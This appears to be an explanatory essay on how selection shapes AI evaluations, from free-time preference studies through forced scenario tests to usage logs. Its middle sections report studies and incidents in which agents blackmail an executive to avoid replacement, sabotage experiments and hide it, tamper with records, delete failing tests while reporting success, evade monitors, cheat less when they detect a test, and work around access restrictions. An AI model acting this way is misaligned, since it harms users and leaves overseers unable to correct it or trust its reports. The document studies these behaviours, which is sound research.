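In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model could write to a memory and message a human operator, and each ran three times, for ten rounds each time. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the model set itself a project, such as inventing an algorithm based on the scent trails of ants. In four it ran experiments on itself, and in seven it philosophized about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophized.

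The consistency is striking, but Szeider ran each model only three times, with settings that kept randomness low for most of them. The instructions also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", which is a hint about what to do.

Wang and colleagues found that the kind of free time models get affects how much their choices differ. They asked their 20 models to write about anything, and a language model labeled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". The same models differed much more when given a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. An evaluator who had seen only the essays would have expected the models to choose similar activities.

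Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether models would follow their stated interests when doing so left them with fewer coins. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about. Then they let each model explore four virtual rooms of letters and answer as many as it liked. One room held letters about the model's stated interests, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering the favorite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In others, the criticism room paid 20 coins and the favorite room paid 2. The table shows the average number of letters that two of the models read in those two rooms.

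| Condition | Opus 4, own interests | Opus 4, criticism | Sonnet 4, own interests | Sonnet 4, criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coins | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Favorite room costs most | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Criticism room pays most | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 favored their stated interests. Paying them to read criticism reversed Sonnet 4's preference and nearly erased Opus 4's. Sonnet 3.7 had no clear favorite without coins but read far more criticism than anything else when paid to do so. As in the Pittsburgh dictator games, changing the price of entry changed which situations the participants entered.

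The comparison with people is limited because the models could spend the coins only on entering the rooms. Each condition had only ten sessions per model, and the two Sonnet models often got stuck in loops. All three models sometimes collected coins by walking in and out of the criticism room without reading anything. Still, the results suggest that a model's choices in free time are a poor guide to its choices at work, where it usually has instructions and a goal.

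### What drives the choice

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside two models for what produces these choices. They had the models choose between pairs drawn from 6,000 tasks and scored each task based on how often the model picked it. They then looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that would predict the scores. A direction here is a weighted combination of the numbers the model computes while reading. On tasks they had held back, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for one model and 0.94 for the other. The predictions stayed fairly accurate on whole topics they had left out, so the direction reflects more than a task's topic.

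In Gemma-3-27B, this direction also affects the choice. When Gilg and colleagues raised it for one task and lowered it for the other, the chance of picking the first task went from about 1% to 99% across the range they tested. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between choices and labels, though they reported this test for only one of the two models.

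The preferences changed when the model played a different character. When the model was told to be evil, its task scores had a slightly negative correlation with its usual ones (−0.15), but the direction found in the ordinary assistant still predicted the evil character's choices somewhat (0.24). Even telling a model that it adored cheese made it favor tasks about cheese. A company's standing instructions to a deployed model could therefore change which tasks the model avoids. An evaluator who measured the same model's choices without those instructions would then misjudge which tasks it avoids in deployment.

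Training can have a similar effect. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on invented articles about how people use AI. Each copy's articles described the same tasks but gave users different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them. They then used Wang and colleagues' method, in which a model must pick a task and do it. The original model clearly preferred tasks that benefited the user to tasks that benefited someone else (score 1.57). This preference almost disappeared in the copy trained to see users as exploitative (0.15). The pattern was less clear in a second model.

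The suspicious copy also attributed bad motives to 78% of harmless requests. It gave less help than the original with harmless requests but more help with malicious ones. Its distrust of users therefore didn't keep it out of dangerous situations, a result that would have been hard to predict from its beliefs.

### How a deployed model can select

A deployed model rarely gets to choose between two tasks. A person sends a request, and the model has to reply somehow. The model can still influence which situations it ends up in, but the ways it can do this differ in how much they can change and in what they leave in the records.

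Refusing is the most widely available way for a model to avoid a task, and the easiest to count, since a refusal usually appears in the transcript. Refusals can also determine which models researchers study. Tagliabue and Dung wanted to give models a questionnaire about well-being, but most of the commercial models they tried declined to answer, some nearly every time. They therefore used three Claude models and one open model that would answer. Their results describe models that answer questions about themselves, which may differ in other ways from models that refuse.

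Deflecting is harder to detect. Someone who asks whether a novel is good enough to publish may get useful advice about chapter length but no verdict. The reply is polite and relevant, so a reviewer has to notice what is missing. In one of Ensign and colleagues' side experiments, a model given a random-word generator used it to avoid giving direct answers. The aversion to unwelcome truths that Wang and colleagues found could also lead models to deflect, but their experiment didn't test for this. Preferences may not affect everything a model does, however. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect.

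A model can end a chat only if the developer lets it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do so in 2023, mainly to avoid controversial output, and users complained that it left too often. Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, could block a user for a chosen period or permanently. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end some conversations, a feature it introduced out of concern for its models' possible welfare. According to Ensign and colleagues, Claude's instructions at that time allowed it to use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation and an explicit warning, and never when someone might be at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence.

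Under rules like these, the tool can't change most measured rates by much, because the difference between the rate in the conversations that remain and the rate in all conversations can't exceed the share that the model ends. If the model ended one conversation in 1,000, a failure rate of 5% could change by at most 0.1 percentage points. A change that small could still matter a great deal for rare behaviors. If a model threatened users in one conversation in 10,000, and only after they had abused it at length, a tool that closed those conversations in time could eliminate the behavior in actual use. A forced test that kept the abuse going would still find it. The tool would have no effect on conversations about suicide, because the instructions required Claude to stay in them.

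Of the ways an agent can select its tasks, picking from a queue is the closest to Wang and colleagues' experiment. An agent working through a company's backlog of software bugs may be free to choose which to fix first. If it runs out of time, the bugs it left for last, which might include the tedious ones, go unfixed. It has in effect declined them without refusing anything. Its record would show completed repairs, and an evaluator could discover the selection only by comparing that record with the list of bugs the agent passed over.

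## Scenario tests of AI agents and how often the scenario arises

A chatbot mostly deals with situations its users bring to it, whereas an agent works through a task in many steps, each of which affects what it meets next. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a program's tests. It failed to convert one of them, deleted it, and reported the tests as converted. An agent that had converted the test would not have had a failure to report or hide.

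### Reaching a situation and acting badly in it

Before an agent can do something harmful, it has to reach a situation in which the act is possible. The chance that the act happens in a given session is therefore a product:

P(harmful act) = P(reaching the situation) × P(act | situation)

If several situations could lead to the act, adding up their products gives the expected number of acts per session.

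Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety evaluation to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The answer estimates only how often the model fails once it is in the scenario, which corresponds to the failure rate in List's formula. It doesn't estimate how likely the model is to reach the scenario, which corresponds to the entry chance, because forcing the scenario sets that chance to 1. An agent partly determines its own chance of reaching a situation, unlike the model in the shop example, where customers and staff determined which problems reached it.

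A difference in how often two agents reach a scenario can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose a careful agent deletes a live database by mistake in one session in 10,000 and hides the mistake half the time. A careless agent does so in one session in 100 and hides it 10% of the time. In a test that begins just after a deletion, the careful agent hides the mistake five times as often. But in 100,000 real sessions, it hides about 5 deletions, while the careless agent hides about 100.

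### Histories the agent did not write

Waiting for the careful agent to delete a database would take about 10,000 test sessions. Evaluators often save time by writing the earlier steps themselves and letting the model continue from there. The test then measures the chance of a bad act after those steps, without showing how unlikely the model was to take them on its own. The prewritten steps can also change what the model does next, because it may continue in the style of the steps it appears to have taken, or may find them odd. Ensign and colleagues found that models left conversations up to four times as often when another model had written the first reply.

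*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, states that the model took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of coding sessions with prewritten beginnings, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the same notes, Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its individual responses.

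The difference between the figures may be larger than the difference in behavior, because the figures describe different acts and an agent gives many responses in a session. An agent that got around a restriction in one response in 10,000 would do so in about 2% of sessions if each session had 200 responses.

Zhang measured the overall rate of misbehavior directly by searching 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of evading a monitor, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. The sessions came from a public collection and from the agents of Transluce, the research organization where Zhang works, so the rates could differ at a bank or a hospital.

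### A scenario with one way out

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is a well-known scenario test of agents. The model plays Alex, an agent that reads all the emails at a fictional company and can send its own without approval. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. From the emails it learns that the company is turning to a more global strategy, that an executive named Kyle will replace it that afternoon with a system that shares the new outlook, and that Kyle is having an affair.

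The researchers then closed off the alternatives to blackmail. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board cannot be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him. Anthropic explains that this channels any misbehavior into one act, which is easier to count and compare between models. The table shows how often each of 16 models blackmailed Kyle in 100 runs. The last column covers runs in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the company's priorities.

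| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
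| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers removed the conflict over goals but kept the threat of replacement. There is therefore no single blackmail rate for agents that face replacement. In a control version with neither the threat nor the conflict, no model blackmailed anybody, although the emails about the affair were still there.

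Each alternative to blackmail that the scenario rules out makes blackmail more likely in the test, but also makes the scenario less likely to arise in real use. The full version requires an agent with unsupervised control of email, a goal that its company is abandoning, an imminent replacement for the agent, an executive with a secret, evidence of the secret in his work email, and nobody available to overrule him. The real probabilities are unknown, but if each of these six conditions held one time in ten, independently of the others, they would all hold one time in a million.

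The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. This kind of search finds situations where misbehavior is likely once the situation arises, and these may not be the ones that produce the most harm. The control version is probably closer to what an email agent would normally encounter. Suppose an agent comes across a compromising email in one session in 1,000 and misuses it in one of every 1,000 such sessions. That gives one harmful act per million sessions, about as many as a scenario with a 96% blackmail rate that arises once in a million sessions. If researchers tested the more common situation with 100 runs, they would have about a 90% chance of seeing no misuse.

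Anthropic said that it knew of no such behavior in real deployments, that the exact scenarios were unlikely to occur, and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. It also suspected that putting so many important facts side by side had made the models more likely to use them. But it considered all the scenarios possible, and expected the risk of something similar to grow as companies use more agents for more purposes.

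The study also provides evidence that the second factor could be higher in a real company. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it labeled real and 6.5% of those it labeled a test. This comparison can't establish that the model's belief about being tested caused the difference, because the model sorted the runs itself and its stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice.

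### Later models and new scenarios

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which simulates an AI company where the model helps to run experiments. The model reads in its instructions that it has worked on the project for two months, and the office messages include objections it supposedly raised to the next experiment. The project lead has responded by restricting its right to post. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would appear to succeed while changing nothing. Gemini had not written any of those objections, and two months of real work might never have led to the dispute.

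Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an action once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 combined runs, although many interfered openly. In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks his agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

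Grok 4.3 interfered with the experiment in 3 of 20 runs but tampered with the founder's records in 19 of 20. A model that goes along with its user does well in the first scenario and badly in the second. Which model does less harm in use therefore depends on how many users are dishonest and how many ask for work that a model might object to.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They searched for failures, often adjusting a scenario to the models they were testing at the time, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would make that model misbehave. The samples are also small, so a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

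Another of their experiments shows how much a forced choice can matter. Models had to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction, usually for ethical reasons. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt warned that it would help train such refusals out of future models. With only two labels available, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong one 85.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 82.2% of the time. When a third label let them decline, these rates fell to 4.4% and 26.7%. None of the Claude models then gave the correct label. Like Lazear and colleagues' reluctant sharers, they mostly opted out when they could. The 85.6% is therefore a fair estimate only for a system that doesn't let the model decline.

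Developers have also trained models to do better on staged tests, so a lower score could reflect either better conduct or recognition of the test. Anthropic's work on such training mostly used models whose initial training predated the blackmail study and so couldn't have included it. Newer models may have been trained on text about it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports brief experiments in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of staged tasks, compared with about 30% for the next best model. On one task, adding a line stating that the environment measured agents' behavior reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% but hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose flawed scoring nobody had designed as a trap.

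Staged tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results, and a correct description moved them in the opposite direction from a false one. So an agent may fail because it has misjudged what the evaluator wants. Anthropic's audits suggest that awareness of testing influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether those choices became better or worse.

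### Scenarios beside real coding sessions

Souly and colleagues compared the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests with real work. They logged how the institute's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a language model summarize each task, and ran the same tasks in a simulation with imitation tools. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The simulation therefore looked fairly real, but all the models found the sabotage scenarios easier to pick out because of the tasks they contained.

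Each scenario combined a research aim, such as making a model less inclined to protect itself, with a job, such as writing training data for that purpose. The researchers also varied whether the assistant was changing itself or another model, and whether it had a user to talk to. A grading model flagged some runs as possible sabotage, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm.

Some of the refusals occurred because the model running the tests, which had instructions to look for misalignment, sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them objectionable. For example, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one to make the model solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and the tested models sometimes refused to help. Souly and colleagues therefore added versions of the scenarios without this pressure to find misalignment. A testing model that is free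 to change tasks can select situations much as a person writing scenarios does.

The logs show that the simulation resembles coding work at one government institute, but not how often a research assistant inside an AI company gets work it objects to, or does so with nobody watching. Such a company could estimate that by counting the tasks in its own logs that match each scenario.

### Asking models what they would do

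Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, instead of building a simulation. One test puts the model in charge of a child and offers two options, keeping the child safe or exposing it to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that we can learn little about agents from such answers.

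They identify two assumptions behind the tests. The first is that a model's answers match what it would do as part of an agent, with tools, memory and software to carry out its decisions. The second is that its behavior carries over from one real situation to another. They mainly question the first assumption, and list four differences between answering test questions and acting as part of an agent: what the model reads, what it can do, how it interacts with its surroundings, and how it processes information.

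Their example is a model that is due for replacement and could secretly copy itself. In the questionnaire version, the model reads about the replacement and the opportunity to copy itself, then says whether it would do so. In the agent's version, the news is in an email about a software update, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. The agent would have to notice the email, realize that it was the model being replaced, think of copying itself and work out how. A model that answers "yes" might never complete these steps, while one that answers "no" might copy itself for some other reason, such as making a backup, without connecting this to the question.

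A questionnaire leaves out nearly everything that determines whether the situation arises, and it records a statement about the act instead of the act itself. Anthropic's blackmail study falls somewhere in between. In its first version, Claude operated a simulated desktop and found the emails itself, but for the comparison of 16 models, the researchers put the emails in the prompt.

Questionnaires can still be useful despite this critique. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young don't object to using them to measure how well models predict people's moral judgments, and they accept that whether the answers carry over to agents is an open question. A defender could also argue that answers don't have to match behavior exactly. Psychologists use questionnaires about extraversion because the answers correlate with how people behave, and answers that ranked agents correctly would be a quick first check.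 This defense needs evidence from testing the same models both on questionnaires and as agents.

### Situations nobody scripted

Agents sometimes misbehave in situations that no evaluator designed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

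In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Haiku used its form to claim that it might have information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

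The page came up by chance, and the model then made up a task that its instructions failed to rule out. An evaluator could now write a forced test in which a model has to decide whether to send a false tip, though few people would have thought of writing one before July 2026. The test would estimate only the last step, which is how often a model sends the tip once it faces that decision.

Most of the cases in the report are what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Agents run into such restrictions far more often than they discover affairs, so even a small chance of working around each restriction could cause many incidents.

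Human error can also create the situation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes hacking exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Anthropic's search found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate in a hacking exercise that the UK institute set for Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

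The 21% estimates the chance of a bad act in one unusual setting, while the count of four incidents depends mostly on how rarely that setting occurred. In its September report on those incidents, Anthropic said that such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That is a claim about how often the setting arises, and running more hacking exercises cannot confirm it.

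An AI agent has already done something close to blackmail in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This case supports the finding from the 2025 tests that agents might try to coerce people who stand in their way, but the obstacle was much more mundane than an imminent shutdown.

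### The case for testing rare situations

A test that forces a rare situation is still worth running if the act it tests for is severe and the agent has many users. Suppose a situation arises once in a million sessions and the agent acts badly in it 40% of the time. A billion sessions would contain 1,000 such situations and 400 bad acts. Few people would care about 400 cases of flattery, but 400 cases of sabotage or blackmail would be a serious problem, even though 99.99996% of sessions would be free of them.

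A random sample of a million real sessions would have about a two in three chance of containing no bad acts. A forced test of 100 runs would estimate the 40% to within about 10 percentage points. If the developer then trained the agent until it acted badly only 1% of the time, the expected number of bad acts in a billion sessions would fall from 400 to 10. Another forced test would clearly show the improvement, but a second sample of a million sessions would probably look the same as the first.

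The total is still only as accurate as the estimate of how often the situation arises. If the situation could arise anywhere from once in 10 million sessions to once in 100,000, the total of 400 could be anywhere from 40 to 4,000. More runs of the forced test wouldn't narrow that range.

Past frequency is an even weaker guide when somebody can create the situation on purpose. In a second scenario from Anthropic's 2025 study, a company that appears to share the agent's goals emails it asking for confidential blueprints. The agent has no proof that the email is genuine. All 16 models sent the blueprints at least some of the time, and three did so in every run. Such an email might never arrive by chance, but a competitor who had read the results could quickly send it to many companies.

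## Usage logs when people choose the model

Usage logs record how often each situation arose in practice, which a forced test cannot measure. They are much less reliable for comparing models, because each log covers only the tasks people brought to that model. People who choose a model may also judge its answers differently from people who avoid it, so logged scores can mislead even when the tasks are the same.

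### Different tasks for different models

Users of the Claude app chose Opus for 34% of the tasks typical of software developers but only 12% of those typical of tutors, according to the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index. This difference biases comparisons between models, and comparing them only on similar tasks removes some of the bias. The report compares users in this way. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, but only about 3 points more often on the same narrowly defined tasks. Practice may explain the remaining gap, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude and so dropped out of the data.

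Selection also complicates estimates of what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them a fixed set of software tasks and estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 2 hours. In the January edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) made a similar estimate from logs and got 3.5 hours for requests sent by customers' software and, by extrapolation, about 19 hours for the Claude app. People using the app can break a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way, which may explain much of the gap. But they also choose the tasks, and if they avoid those they expect the model to fail, the logs overstate what it could do across all tasks. Anthropic adds that a better model might not raise the logged success rate, because users might bring it harder problems.

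A larger log still covers only the people who chose the service. *State of AI* (2026) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and finds that creative roleplay is unexpectedly popular. That is good evidence about OpenRouter's customers, who may use AI quite differently from people with a ChatGPT subscription.

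### When taste affects both the choice and the score

A reader who likes brevity may pick a terse model and rate its summaries highly. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses this example to explain "confounded model choice", in which the same trait affects both which model a person uses and how they judge its output.

Suppose half of all readers like brevity and half like detail, and 90% of each group pick the model that suits them. The table shows the scores they would give out of 10.

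| | Terse model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who like brevity | 9 | 6 |
| Readers who like detail | 4 | 8 |
| Average if everyone used the model | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Average in the log | 8.5 | 7.8 |

The wordy model is better on average, but the terse one looks better in the log. Comparing scores for the same article wouldn't fix this, because nine in ten of the people who scored a terse summary like terse summaries. An analyst who knew each reader's taste could reweight the scores, but logs rarely record taste. A router that picks models based on a customer's history could create the same problem, even though the customer doesn't choose the model.

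### Adding an experiment and replay

Jin and Syrgkanis describe the problem with a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. *U* is the user's unrecorded traits, *A* the model, *M* its output and *Y* the score:

*U* → *A* → *M* → *Y*

*U* → *Y*

A fifth variable, *X*, is the context, such as the article to summarize, and can affect all the others. The bias arises because *U* affects both the choice of model and the score. In the graph, the user's hidden traits don't directly change the output, and the model affects the score only through what it writes. The second assumption would fail if people gave a summary higher marks because they knew an expensive model had written it.

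The method uses a large usage log, a small randomized experiment, and offline replay. The experiment assigns models at random and has to stay small because it disrupts people's work. Offline replay involves running any of the models on stored contexts and collecting the outputs, much as developers do when they forecast a model's behavior from old conversations.

The main theorem states that the experiment and replay together are enough to find each model's value. Let *r*(*x*, *m*) be the average score that output *m* gets in context *x* during the experiment. Then

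value of model *a* in context *x* = average of *r*(*x*, *M*) over the outputs *M* that *a* produces in replay

and averaging this over contexts gives the model's overall value. In the example, chance decides who reads which summary, so readers of both kinds score terse and wordy summaries equally often. The experiment then gives 6.5 for a terse summary and 7 for a wordy one. If replay shows that some model writes tersely 40% of the time, its value is 0.4 × 6.5 + 0.6 × 7, or 6.8.

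With enough ratings, the experiment alone would give the average score of every model in it. But 100 ratings spread over 20 models is only five per model. Replay lets a rating of one model's summary count toward every model that writes similar summaries. The theorem doesn't use the log, so bias in the log can't invalidate it. The log is used only to make the estimates less noisy, and it can sometimes make them worse.

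The proof relies on five assumptions. The experiment must assign models at random. Replay must reproduce what the model would have written in ordinary use, and the experiment must cover outputs of that kind. People must score outputs by the same standards in the experiment as in ordinary use. The contexts in the experiment must match those in the target population. Given the context and the model, the output must be independent of the user's hidden traits.

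This last assumption is the most restrictive, because it limits the theorem to one request and one reply. A reader who likes brevity may respond to a long summary by asking for a shorter one, and the next summary then depends on the reader's taste as well as on the article. Replaying that request with a terse model doesn't help, since a reader whose first summary was short would not have sent it. Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge that the assumption generally fails in longer exchanges. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most work by AI agents, including most of the situations where they might hide a mistake or get around a restriction.

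### How well the methods worked

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of combining the log with the experiment. They measured regret, which is how far the recommended model's score falls below the best model's score for the same context, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The first test used news summaries, with scores generated by a known formula so that the right answers were known. It varied how strongly hidden traits affected the choice of model, across six levels. With 20,000 logged ratings and 20 experimental ones, pooling both sources and using the experiment to set the log's weight worked best at every level. With 100 experimental ratings, the experiment alone worked best at five of the six levels.

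When the log had 2,000 ratings and the experiment had 100, the experiment alone was never best. The experiment's result doesn't depend on the log, so at those five levels the best method that used the log must have done worse with ten times as many logged ratings. A larger biased log may have pulled the estimates more strongly toward the wrong answer. But the gaps were all below 0.002, so chance could also explain this.

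The second test used real summaries that 20 systems wrote of 48 difficult news articles. A language model scored each summary's faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four imaginary types of reader gave these qualities different weights. Jin and Syrgkanis then simulated the log and the experiment by sampling from these scores. The table shows the average regret.

| Logged ratings | Experimental ratings | Pooled | Log only | Experiment only |
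|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0120 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0120 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 |

The log alone was surprisingly good at picking models, perhaps because its bias mostly preserved the models' order. The differences are hard to separate from chance, since even the experiment-only method, which ignores the log, had a regret with 20 ratings of 0.0170 in one row and 0.0140 in another. When only nearly perfect summaries earned a high score, regret rose for every method, and was lower for the experiment alone (0.038) than for pooling (0.042).

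The log's bias mattered more for estimating each model's average score. With 20,000 logged ratings, estimates from the log alone had a typical error of 0.048. Measuring their errors on experimental ratings and correcting for them reduced this to 0.041 with 200 experimental ratings and 0.031 with 800. Estimates from 800 experimental ratings alone had a typical error of 0.060, so the log was still useful when experimental ratings were available.

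The third test used coding agents' attempts to fix real software problems. The score depended on whether the fix worked and on how small, local and focused the change was. When success had a weight below about 0.25 in the score, the best results generally came from a method that used the log to learn which features of a change to look at, but took the scores from the experiment. Above that weight, methods that used the logged scores did better. The best method therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to measure, and Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that choosing one for deployment would still require a live randomized trial.

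### Who supplies the ratings

Even when chance picks the model, people can decline to rate its output. Paid raters may skip disturbing conversations, for example, and the ratings that remain will make a chatbot look safer than it is. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a correction for this and for raters who differ from the people the evaluator cares about. Their estimate has two parts:

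average predicted rating in the target population + average of weight × (actual rating − predicted rating) in the sample

The predictions come from a statistical model trained on the available human ratings. The model also uses ratings from a language model told to answer as a person of a given age, education and so on. The weight is larger for raters and conversations that are more common in the target population than in the sample, and for those less likely to produce a rating. Missing ratings count as zero in the second average.

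Suppose half the conversations are mild and deserve a harm rating of 1, and half are disturbing and deserve a 3, so the true average is 2. Raters complete all the mild ones but only a quarter of the disturbing ones, so the plain average of their ratings is 1.4. If the prediction is a useless 1.5 for every conversation but the weights are right (1 for mild, 4 for disturbing), the correction adds 0.5 and the estimate is 2. If the predictions are perfect but the weights are wrong, the correction is zero and the estimate is again 2. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right. In real data neither is perfect, and the guarantee requires the product of their errors to shrink quickly as the sample grows.

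Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets where they could control how much the sample differed from the target. The table shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average.

| Method | Fully synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, an existing method | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PRISM and DICES are both collections of real chatbot conversations, but only the DICES test used human ratings. The new method did worst on that test, though it still reduced the average error from 0.10 to 0.02 on a four-point scale. The simulated dropout was realistic, since DICES had excluded 15.4% of its raters for failing attention checks, and 6.9% of PRISM's participants gave no ratings after completing the first survey.

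The correction accounts only for recorded differences. It assumes that raters with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate a conversation the same in the sample as in the target population. Age and education may not capture how easily someone takes offense. If easily offended people are more likely to skip disturbing conversations, the estimate will still be too low.

### Developers who kept tasks out of an experiment

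People can also decide which tasks enter a randomized experiment. In early 2025, METR ran a study in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second study began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) reported in February that selection had made its results unreliable.

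Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse, but METR thinks the main cause was that developers had come to expect more from AI.

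Suppose AI reduces completion time by 5% on four out of five tasks and by 90% on the fifth. The average saving is 22%, but if developers withhold all the tasks with the 90% saving from the study, the measured average is 5%. In List's terms, entry into the study covaries negatively with the effect, and random assignment doesn't correct this.

In the second study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first study (uncertainty range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these estimates are likely lower bounds on the speedup, which could be much higher for the developers and tasks missing from the study.

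Some selection probably affected the first study too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. In the second study, selection continued after random assignment because some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them.

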